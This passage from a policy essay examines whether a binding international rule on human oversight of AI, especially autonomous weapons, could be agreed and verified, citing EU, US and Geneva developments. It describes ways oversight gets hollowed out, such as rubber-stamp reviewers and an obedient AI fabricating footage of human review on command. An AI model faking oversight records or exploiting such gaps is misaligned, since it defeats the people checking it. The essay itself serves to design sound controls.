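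It is less clear how much the accord changed. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed the evidence for the committee in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*. Their figures, as reported in Third World Network's *BIS study confirms some perceptions of Basle accord*, show that the average capital ratio at major G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, but they could not say whether the rule or investor pressure caused the rise. They also thought some banks had learned to exploit the crude risk categories, which made the requirement less meaningful. Van Roy (2008), in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour in the Early 1990s*, compared banks in six countries and found that weakly capitalised banks raised their ratios faster than strong ones only in the United States.

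A common rule did not remove every advantage either. Japanese banks had used cheap funding to help capture over a third of international lending. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) estimates that the accord made their shareholders 31.63% richer and had no significant effect on other banks' shareholders. This suggests that the Japanese banks kept their pricing advantage.

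An oversight rule would be harder to express as a number. Regulators could limit how many decisions each reviewer handles in a day, but a firm could meet the limit by hiring reviewers who approve everything.

### Ships that change flags

Shipping comes closest to a case of states purely undercutting each other. An owner in Greece can register a ship in Liberia without moving the ship, the crew or the office. The ship then falls mainly under Liberian law. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40% of the world's shipping capacity. Registries earn fees from owners, so they have a reason to keep taxes low and rules light.

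In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities responded by signing the Paris Memorandum, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports and can detain unsafe ones. They publish how each flag's ships perform and inspect riskier ships more often, so a flag with a poor record can delay a ship and cost its owner money. The memorandum is not a treaty, although EU law later made inspections compulsory for member states. But inspectors mostly apply standards from treaties, such as the convention on the safety of life at sea, and can apply them even to ships from countries that never joined those treaties.

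Both sides of the argument over Claim C can use this example, because binding treaties set the standards while a non-binding agreement organised much of the checking. The checking works because a ship has to enter port, where an inspector can lower a lifeboat or look for rust. Inspectors also read records of how long the crew have rested, but a captain can falsify those much more easily than the condition of the ship. A rule on human oversight would rely heavily on records like these, and a company's decisions don't have to pass through another country where inspectors could check them.

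### The European delay

The EU's AI Act is the most important test so far of whether a large market will keep a rule on human oversight. It requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

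The oversight duty remains in the Act, but its effect may come later than these dates suggest. If a company sells the first unit of a system before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies update AI often, so this exemption may not last long for most products. The EU also softened a duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. This could weaken oversight, because a reviewer who does not understand a system can do little more than approve its decisions.

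The regulation gives three main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, countries were slow to set up national authorities, and keeping the old date could have sharply raised costs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, supports the first reason. It reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, published the first standard for the high-risk rules only in October 2026, and were still developing the rest.

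Officials also talked about competitiveness. The Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna calls the new law a step "towards a more competitive European Union" in the Council's announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it warned that delays in preparing for the rules could raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech* (2025) reports that the US government, large technology companies and European groups also put fierce pressure on the EU to change the Act. EU officials feared that provoking President Trump might lead him to start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence to Ukraine. An unnamed official said that the EU had been "engaging" with Washington about adjustments to the Act, although the Commission told Fortune (2025) that it remained fully behind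 the legislation. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, adds that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels had grown by more than a third in two years, to €151 million a year. Poland and Denmark also favoured deregulation.

A tariff threat differs from a regulatory race to the bottom because it can work even if no company would ever move. In a race, Europe would loosen its rules because companies preferred America's weaker ones. Two governments in a race might both welcome a treaty that set a common rule, but a government that uses threats to weaken its neighbour's rules probably does not want one. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to lobby against the EU's digital laws.

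The delay is therefore weak evidence for a race. Fear of falling behind probably played some part, but the missing standards could explain much of the postponement on their own. The same regulation also adds a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, so the EU was not simply deregulating. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. If standards are ready by the next deadline, in December 2027, and the EU postpones the duties again, competition will be a more convincing explanation.

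### American states add duties

American states are moving in the other direction. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, describes three new laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the law will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

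None of the three requires a company that uses AI to keep a person involved in its decisions. SB 53 comes closest, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes certain crimes and cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight. A developer has to explain how it manages such risks, but a bank can buy the developer's model and let it approve every loan without human review.

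Colorado went further in 2024, passing a law that let people appeal when an AI system turned them down for a job or a loan, with a human reviewing the decision where technically feasible. The law firm Proskauer says Colorado's approach should feel different to organisations that use AI and had thought most state AI laws irrelevant to them. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a later court fight over it.

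| Law | Status | Human oversight of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Required for high-risk uses |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Postponed in 2025, later contested in court | Human review on appeal, where feasible |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required |
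| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Not required |

The laws that require some human oversight are the ones that legislators postponed. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and both laws also imposed many other duties. But one would expect this difference if governments find it easier to ask a few rich developers for documents than to tell thousands of employers how to make decisions.

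The three developer laws also show that competition between states does not always prevent regulation. California passed the first of them even though it is home to many leading AI companies and had the most to lose if they left. The duties cost such large companies little, and a developer can write one safety framework and use it in every state. These conditions help a strict rule spread, but most of them would be missing for a rule on how companies manage themselves.

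### Washington's attempts to override the states

The main threat to these laws comes from the federal government. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in the summer of 2025 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have overridden state AI laws. That December, congressional leaders left a similar proposal out of the annual defence bill. Trump then issued an executive order. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the order directed officials to draft a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, and cited the burden of compliance and slower innovation as reasons. The White House released its recommendations in March 2026.

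In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a narrower version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A state law about how a hospital or bank uses AI might therefore survive. In September, Congress was not expected to take significant action on AI before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states have kept legislating despite Trump's warning.

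In early November 2026, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they do not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). This is clear evidence of a stated motive, but it does not show that American rules would be stricter if China were further behind. A president who dislikes regulation for other reasons could still use China as a convenient argument against it. To show an effect, someone would need to find a particular rule that the government dropped or weakened because of competition with China.

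### Civilian and military rules

For civilian rules, the evidence supports only part of the assumption behind Claim C. Governments worry openly about competitiveness, and the labour studies suggest that competition for investment can weaken enforcement. But none of these cases shows a state weakening a rule on human oversight because another state's oversight rule was looser. Hiring and lending mostly happen where the applicants live, so national law should be able to protect human review of those decisions without a treaty. Ordinary management decisions are more exposed to competition between states, but the European and American laws above do not require a human to approve them. Other states have therefore had little to undercut, and it is hard to tell whether the absence of such rules reflects regulatory chill or a lack of interest.

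The theory is stronger for military rules, because a state that loses a war cannot make up for it with a large market. American officials have said they may be compelled to build lethal autonomous weapons if their competitors do. Yet the Pentagon first adopted its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, though no treaty required it, and kept its special review when it revised the directive in 2023. The pending update could still weaken that review. The AI Act excludes military systems, so its postponement is no evidence either way. Secrecy also makes the question harder to answer, since an army can relax its practice without changing any published rule, much as governments in the labour studies could keep their laws and stop enforcing them.

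If military rules do weaken in this way, the remedies that worked for cars and ships will help little. The nearest military equivalent of access to a large market is membership of an alliance. The United States could refuse to share intelligence or weapons with allies that remove human approval, and many allies would probably keep it in response. But this threat would not work on Russia and China, whose weapons worry American planners most, because they don't receive either from the United States.

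## What a binding rule on human oversight would require

Even if the United States, Russia and China were all willing to accept a rule on human oversight, an army or a company could comply with the simplest version and change almost nothing. That version would be a single sentence requiring a human to approve every important decision that an AI system makes.

Suppose an organisation's AI system proposes 1,000 decisions a day. If reviewing each one takes three minutes, the organisation needs 50 hours of review a day, or nine reviewers working six hours each. At 20 seconds per decision, the work takes about five and a half hours, and one reviewer is enough. A human approves every decision in both cases, but the faster review saves eight salaries. Under the rule, competition would therefore push rivals to shorten the review instead of removing the reviewer. Both companies in the delegation game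 could obey the rule and still end up close to −3 each.

### Which decisions the rule covers

The word "important" could cover the launch of nuclear weapons, other uses of force, a state's power to arrest or detain people, and control of large companies and infrastructure such as power grids. Existing texts each cover some of these areas.

The narrowest rule would cover nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, but they did so in a statement after a meeting rather than in a treaty, so either government can abandon it. The statement also doesn't cover the steps that lead to the decision. In Critch's example of two hostile countries, people had orders to retaliate whenever a system reported an attack, so the system in effect made the decision. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States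 went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. A nuclear clause would need that wider scope so that a person also judges whether the warning is real.

For other weapons, the most detailed text comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition if the type of target is set in advance. The group adopted an amended, non-binding version on 4 September 2026, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reports that all 128 states in the convention agreed on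 the basic elements. A conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

On the last day of the talks, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. An army therefore could not exempt a drone by calling it supervised if the drone could attack alone. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have selected and a class of targets from which the system chooses. Drones with orders to destroy any tank in a valley would fall under the definition, while drones sent after one formation apparently would not. The distinction doesn't settle what happens if the formation scatters before the drones arrive.

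Two texts with more legal force do not cover military uses. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses, including some in policing, border control, hiring and lending, but excludes military and national security uses. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a convention on AI that excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. The convention applies mainly to public authorities. For private companies, each party can apply the convention's duties or choose other measures. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, but a year later it still lacked the five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, that it needs to take effect.

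The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that goes beyond the Geneva text. It concentrates on what a weapon may attack.

| Text | Legal force | Decisions it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding in the EU, with the main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | High-risk civilian uses | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
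| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties once in force | Mainly public authorities, excluding defence | Oversight suited to the context and risk |
| Geneva elements, 2026 | Not binding | Autonomous weapons | Human judgement and control to ensure lawful use |
| ICRC proposals, 2026 | Proposed treaty wording | Autonomous weapons | No autonomous attacks on people, and narrower limits on objects |
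| US–China statement, 2024 | Not binding | Nuclear use | Human control of the decision |

None of these texts covers the ordinary management of companies. A clause that did would need a threshold, or it would apply to every purchase order. It could cover only very large firms and operators of essential infrastructure, and reserve a short list of decisions for people, such as taking over a competitor or cutting off a city's electricity. Company law in many countries already reserves mergers for a shareholder vote. The list should also include any change to the AI system's own instructions and limits. In Critch's example, the directors lost their influence by telling their automated chief executive to consult them less, so requiring a meeting that the board could not cancel would address the problem more directly than requiring a person to sign every contract.

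### Why reviewers stop reviewing

Governments required human oversight of software long before AI agents existed. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies in a 2022 article. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote his conclusion that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". Green added that these policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate, since an agency can always point to the person overseeing them. He proposed shifting the main burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its reviewers could do their job, and give the public a say before going ahead.

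Many of the tools in that literature produced a single recommendation, such as a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Agents are harder to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a user who must do their own work while following an agent's plan, its choice of tools and its exchanges with other software. The agent repeatedly stops to ask for permission, and users eventually pay little attention to what they are permitting. Experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People are also more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own.

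Reviewers also lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues apply the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare cases that need them. The three researchers also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve fluent summaries that are easy to skim, and if developers train the next version on those approvals, they reward the style that made the users careless.

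This is a position paper, and the evidence about agents is still early. That evidence includes programmers' own accounts of boredom and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. But aviation and other industries have a long record of people struggling to watch a machine that rarely fails, and the 97 emails that nobody acted on at Knight Capital fit that record well.

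Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better alignment will make oversight obsolete. They reply that the objection relies on progress nobody has demonstrated, and that laws already require oversight. They doubt a perfect agent is possible, because different users want conflicting things. They point out that training on people's preferences cannot correct for careless reviewers if those reviewers supply the preferences.

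Most of this reply fails if AI is obedient, because it depends on agents making mistakes or misleading people. The point about conflicting users still holds, since a system that obeys a mining company may harm the village downstream. Obedience can even make empty compliance easier. A company that wants quick approvals could tell its system to write proposals that reviewers will approve with little scrutiny, and the system would do it well.

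Comparing an obedient system's actions with its instructions will reveal very little, so a reviewer has to ask whether the instructions are lawful and still make sense. Existing texts hardly address these questions. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight should "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Under the Geneva draft, weapons need "context-appropriate" human control so that their use complies with the law. Both treat oversight as a way to prevent bad results, so a state whose weapon broke the laws of war less often without human involvement could argue that hardly any control was appropriate.

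### Who decides, and what they need

A rule that requires only "a human" can be met by someone who doesn't know what the system does. The Geneva draft calls for a "responsible chain of command and control" in which a person assesses the legal obligations. The AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also generally requires two such people to separately confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers see the system's answer first, because they are then likely to make the same mistake.

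Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest matching the type of oversight to the risk. People would monitor low-risk systems and step in when something went wrong, but would take part in riskier decisions as they happened. In areas such as defence, people would also keep ultimate authority over the system's objectives. This resembles the reserved list for companies, because people still choose the aims without approving each step. Kandikatla and Radeljić also cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a machine they could not really control. To avoid this, a treaty should hold the state or company responsible if it gives reviewers too little time, instead of blaming the reviewer who signed off.

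The reviewer should also not gain from approving a decision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating reviewers from those who benefit from approval, and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. A bank can separate them by having someone who isn't paid by commission approve the loans. This is harder in a battle because the commander who orders an attack badly wants it to succeed, though armies could give a legal adviser the power to stop it.

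To judge a proposal, the reviewer must understand the system that made it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a coalition of campaign groups, calls users' functional understanding a key component of meaningful human control. The Geneva text became weaker on this point. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair says that understanding "is difficult to ensure" and that a revised paragraph requires only that it be possible. The EU similarly softened its duty on staff training. A treaty could avoid the difficulty by requiring reviewers to pass an examination on the system they supervise.

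Review time is the easiest of these requirements to weaken, and none of the five texts sets a minimum. A minimum of three minutes per decision would be simple to write, but a reviewer could leave the case open for three minutes without reading it. A limit on how many decisions one person may approve would work slightly better. With a limit of 120 a day, the organisation with 1,000 decisions a day would have to employ nine reviewers, so it would save little by rushing them. The limit would have to vary with the type of decision, because 120 may be too few for small refunds and far too many for air strikes.

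Reviewers also need the power to refuse, which depends on what happens if nobody answers. If the system goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, an overworked reviewer approves by default whatever they don't get to in time. A model clause could read: *The system may not act until a trained person has approved the action. That person must have had enough time and information to disagree, and must lose nothing by refusing.* The clause would need an exception for actions that only make things safer, such as shutting down an overheating reactor.

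### Testing whether the control is real

A reviewer may have enough time to disagree with a decision and still not think about it. Mitchell and colleagues list several warning signs that a reviewer is no longer paying attention, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or the reviewer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive reviewer would also approve most of a good system's decisions.

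The most useful suggestion is to plant known errors among the proposals and count how many the reviewer catches. If an inspector planted 20 errors and set a pass mark of 13, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors would pass about 97% of the time, while one who catches 40% would pass about 2% of the time. The test would distinguish the two reviewers without anyone having to define a proper review.

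Planted errors become more important as AI improves. If a system makes one mistake in 100,000 decisions, a reviewer who checks 1,000 a day will see a real mistake about once every 100 days, too rarely to measure the reviewer's performance or keep them alert. For an obedient system, the planted cases should include proposals that follow instructions perfectly but would break the law or serve an aim the principal has given up.

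Reviewers could also record their own decision in some cases before seeing the machine's. Doing this for 50 of the 1,000 decisions, at 15 minutes each, would take another 12.5 hours a day, or slightly more than two reviewers' time. That is expensive, but it keeps reviewers in practice and shows how often they would have decided differently from the machine.

These tests have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to monitor staff for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. Planting a false target in a live air campaign could also kill someone if the reviewer missed it and nobody removed it in time, so armies would have to run that test in exercises, where officers may be more careful than in a war.

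Any such test depends on records. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, but a log of the system's actions does not include what the reviewer saw. A records clause should cover the proposal, the information on the reviewer's screen, the time spent, any questions asked and the answer. It should also cover every change to the system's instructions and who ordered it, because with obedient AI, people make the important decisions through those instructions. None of this requires a state to share source code or training data. Turkey insisted at the Geneva talks that the text must not require such sharing.

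### Missile defence and other exceptions

A rule cannot require a person to approve each shot from a gun that has ten seconds to shoot down a rocket. But if the rule exempted every decision that leaves no time for a person, the exemption would grow as competition sped up, because a rival's faster AI reduces the time available to everyone. It would eventually cover most of the decisions the rule was written for.

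An exception based on the target is more stable. A rocket in flight does not move faster because the other side has bought better software, and it cannot turn out to be a car carrying civilians. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A warship's military nature does not change from hour to hour, whereas a civilian bus can be a lawful target in the morning, while it carries soldiers, and protected by the afternoon. Earlier Geneva drafts contained this restriction, but the July 2026 version did not.

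A missile defence system would meet the ICRC's condition without any special exception. But a friendly warplane is also a military object, so the condition would not have saved the two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003, and someone still has to be able to stop the weapon.

Other exceptions could be much wider than they look. Turkey stated for the record that it understands one of the Geneva paragraphs to allow autonomous functions within limits a human has already authorised, including for navigation and "self-protection". Navigation is fairly harmless, but "self-protection" could cover an armed drone that fires at anyone who approaches it. A treaty could allow self-protection against incoming missiles and require a person's approval for anything else. If it allowed emergency waivers, each should require a named minister's signature and expire within days.

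### Limits in place of approval

People can also control a weapon by setting limits on it before they send it out. The December draft tells states to limit the attacks a weapon can carry out by itself, by type of target, duration, area and number. The weapon may not significantly change its mission without a person's involvement, and either people must be able to deactivate it in time or it must be able to disable itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the talks on 1 September, urged states to keep these measures.

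Such limits make a large drone attack manageable without making it automatic. Suppose each authorisation covers up to ten attacks on one type of vehicle, in one area, for one hour. A thousand attacks would then need 100 authorisations. At 15 minutes each, those would take 25 hours, instead of 250 hours to check every target, though checking an area probably takes longer than checking one vehicle. The officer would know less about each target but would still make a real decision about something a person can grasp.

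The ICRC would add a complete ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that search for human targets. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks, such as attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to policing. According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the ICRC also want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict.

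As AI became more predictable, the ban on unpredictable weapons would cover fewer of them, and it might not cover an army's perfectly obedient drones at all. The ban on targeting people would still apply to those drones, because it depends on whom they attack. If obedient AI is the danger, the ban on targeting people is therefore the more durable of the two. Critics who share Arkin's view would answer that it also rules out a robot that tells fighters from civilians better than a frightened soldier does.

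In a submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC said that human control should guide how states draft and interpret a treaty "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement". A treaty could therefore consist entirely of limits and prohibitions. These would be more concrete than a duty to exercise judgement, and a reviewer could not satisfy them by approving decisions faster. But the machine would decide alone within the limits, and states could loosen them. The ICRC (2026) already sees a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armies use autonomous weapons.

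Businesses could have similar limits. A firm's AI system might have to wait a week before closing a plant. If every competitor waits the same week, nobody gains by skipping it, much as batch auctions remove the advantage of trading a few microseconds faster. A company would lose nothing by letting a director read the proposal during that week, though the delay would not force any director to do so.

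A treaty would have to make any limits it contained mandatory. The December draft says that states "should" ensure human control through the measures it lists, but it uses "shall" in a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. In September, the chair removed a paragraph on that subject because some states objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened their existing obligations. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report still affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with international law, though Russia and the United States weakened the text. Russia later said that states should choose the specific forms of control themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*,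 which could allow a state to choose 20 seconds per target.

### Which harms each clause would prevent

People who disagree about whether principals who delegate end up worse off (Claim B) worry about different harms, and some worry about none. A clause is worth the burden it imposes only if it prevents a harm that someone can name.

| Clause | Harm it could prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
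| A person judges both the warning and the nuclear response | A war that starts with a false alarm | The person believes the false alarm |
| Limits on the number, area and duration of attacks | Escalation between fast systems | Mistakes within the limits |
| No autonomous attacks on people | A ruler using obedient weapons against a crowd | Soldiers who are willing to fire |
| A board cannot cancel its meetings with the AI system | Directors losing track of their company | Directors who understand and carry on |
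| Planted errors and regular work without AI | Reviewers losing their skills | Too few people entering the profession |

The loss of customers in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is missing from the table because no oversight clause would prevent it.

The public's loss of leverage is harder to address, because requiring human approval does not make the state depend on its citizens again. Suppose a government wants to detain 10,000 opponents and the law requires an official to approve each arrest. At 20 seconds per approval, ten officials could approve them all in a day, and almost any government can find ten loyal officials. In the past, thousands of police officers had to go along with such an order, which gave the public some protection. To preserve some of that protection, a clause on state coercion would have to limit how many arrests one official may approve, or require that each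 arrest be carried out by a human officer with the right to refuse. Either requirement would be deliberately inefficient, and governments would probably resist it more than any other part of the rule.

The case for requiring a person to approve each decision is much weaker in business. A supplier contract rarely threatens anyone outside the two companies, and if Davidson is right about aligned AI, a director who overrules the system will often make the contract worse. The rule could exempt such decisions and protect only the board's power to change the system's aims. It should not cover medical diagnosis either. The main harm in the table for a doctor who reads scans is the loss of skill, and a hospital can prevent that with regular practice on old scans, without letting the doctor overrule a better diagnosis.

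## Whether such a rule could be agreed, checked and enforced

The case for a binding rule is strongest for weapons, and governments have discussed it longest in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention leaves the actual limits to five separate protocols, on subjects such as landmines and blinding lasers. The most recent protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

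The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can veto a proposal. This keeps the major military powers in the talks, because the other members can't outvote them.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a treaty had been growing before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained.

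Fewer countries have asked for a binding text. Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states at the conference as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes all 98 as supporters.

Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of two years. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish in one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On the last night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and then accepted an instrument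 with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

The expert group will therefore draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. On paper, drafting an instrument goes further than the group's previous task, which was to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of the GGE on LAWS.

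Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a press release reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a binding mandate and that the main work was still to come, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called it "an empty agreement".

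The Swiss are right that all the main military powers have now agreed to draft something. But the critics are more convincing, since Russia and the United States can each block a binding rule in 2028 as they did in 2026. Two more years of talks also risk a "consensus spree", in which states keep deleting paragraphs until nobody objects. Belgium warned against this before the September session, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

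### Do the refusing states want the rule?

The United States and Russia both opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, even though it would protect them from each other. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Supporters of a treaty tend to describe the great powers as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. If they were, each would want a rule that bound all of them. They would argue about inspections and who had to sign first, and each would offer to accept the rule if the others did. Reports of the conference mention no such offer.

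Agreeing to negotiate would also have committed them to very little, because either could have vetoed the final text. A government that wanted mutual restraint, and doubted only that it was achievable, would have had good reason to negotiate.

This evidence is suggestive, but a government trapped by competition might have refused too. It might expect its rivals to break the rule secretly while it obeyed, and so prefer no treaty at all. It might also avoid negotiations because a state that has spent two years helping to write a treaty looks worse if it then refuses to sign. American officials have said that competitors might compel them to build lethal autonomous weapons, which suggests that their government is trapped in this way.

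One way to test whether governments want mutual restraint would be to offer a draft treaty that took effect only once the United States, Russia and China had all joined, and that let each check the others' compliance. A government that wants mutual restraint should at least discuss it. One that refuses probably expects to gain more from its own weapons than it loses from its rivals'. Such a government believes Claim B is false in its own case, so the argument for a treaty would have to be that the weapons harm outsiders or that the government has misjudged its interests.

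Support from the states that push hardest for the treaty doesn't settle the question either. None of the seven that proposed the one-year deadline is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, so they would give up little under the rule.

### The same drone with and without a person

Suppose the powers did want the rule. They would still have to know whether the others were keeping it, and that is unusually difficult.

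Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, although an operator is supposed to approve each attack. An inspector who took one apart would find the same engine, camera and computer whether or not the drone needed that approval. The difference may be a single setting, which an army could change in an hour and change back before the next visit. Inspectors could watch crews destroy the medium-range land-based missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up in 1987, but they could not confirm in the same way that an army had given up a setting for good.

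Inspectors could test a drone's abilities by cutting its radio link at a test range and seeing whether it still attacks. The Geneva draft defines autonomous weapons by this kind of ability, so the test would show which weapons fall under the rules. It would not show whether a person was in charge of an autonomous weapon on a given day, and a software update could give a drone the ability the day after a test found that it lacked it.

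A ban on the ability itself would be easier to check than a duty to keep people in control. But it would prohibit most missile defences, and the Altius even when its operator is careful, so armies would resist it much more strongly.

### Records, locks and witnesses

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann made an early proposal for checking human control in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would keep tamper-resistant records of what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. The records could stay unpublished, but an international body would hold a short code, called a cryptographic hash, calculated from each one. If investigators later questioned an attack, the army would hand over the record and they would recalculate the code. If anyone had altered even one frame of video, the new code would not match the original.

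Investigators could check a random sample of attack records. If an army carried out 1,000 attacks and 100 of them had no human order, a sample of 20 records would include at least one of the 100 about 88% of the time. If only ten attacks had no human order, the same sample would catch one about 18% of the time. Sampling would therefore detect a general practice more reliably than an occasional lapse. An attack with no code would be suspicious, provided that investigators heard about it from the people it hit.

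A matching code proves that nobody changed the record after the code was sent, but the record may have been false from the start. Obedient AI makes this problem worse, because it will fake footage of an officer studying a target if its government tells it to. The code would have to leave the control station within seconds of the order, before anyone could make a convincing forgery, and even then an army could have forgeries ready in advance. Even a genuine record can't show whether the officer was thinking.

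Armies would dislike handing over the records, because an operator's screen shows how well the sensors work and sometimes where the intelligence came from. No government is likely to hand them over while the war continues. Most checks would therefore happen months later and would deter only leaders who expected to be in office or in court by then.

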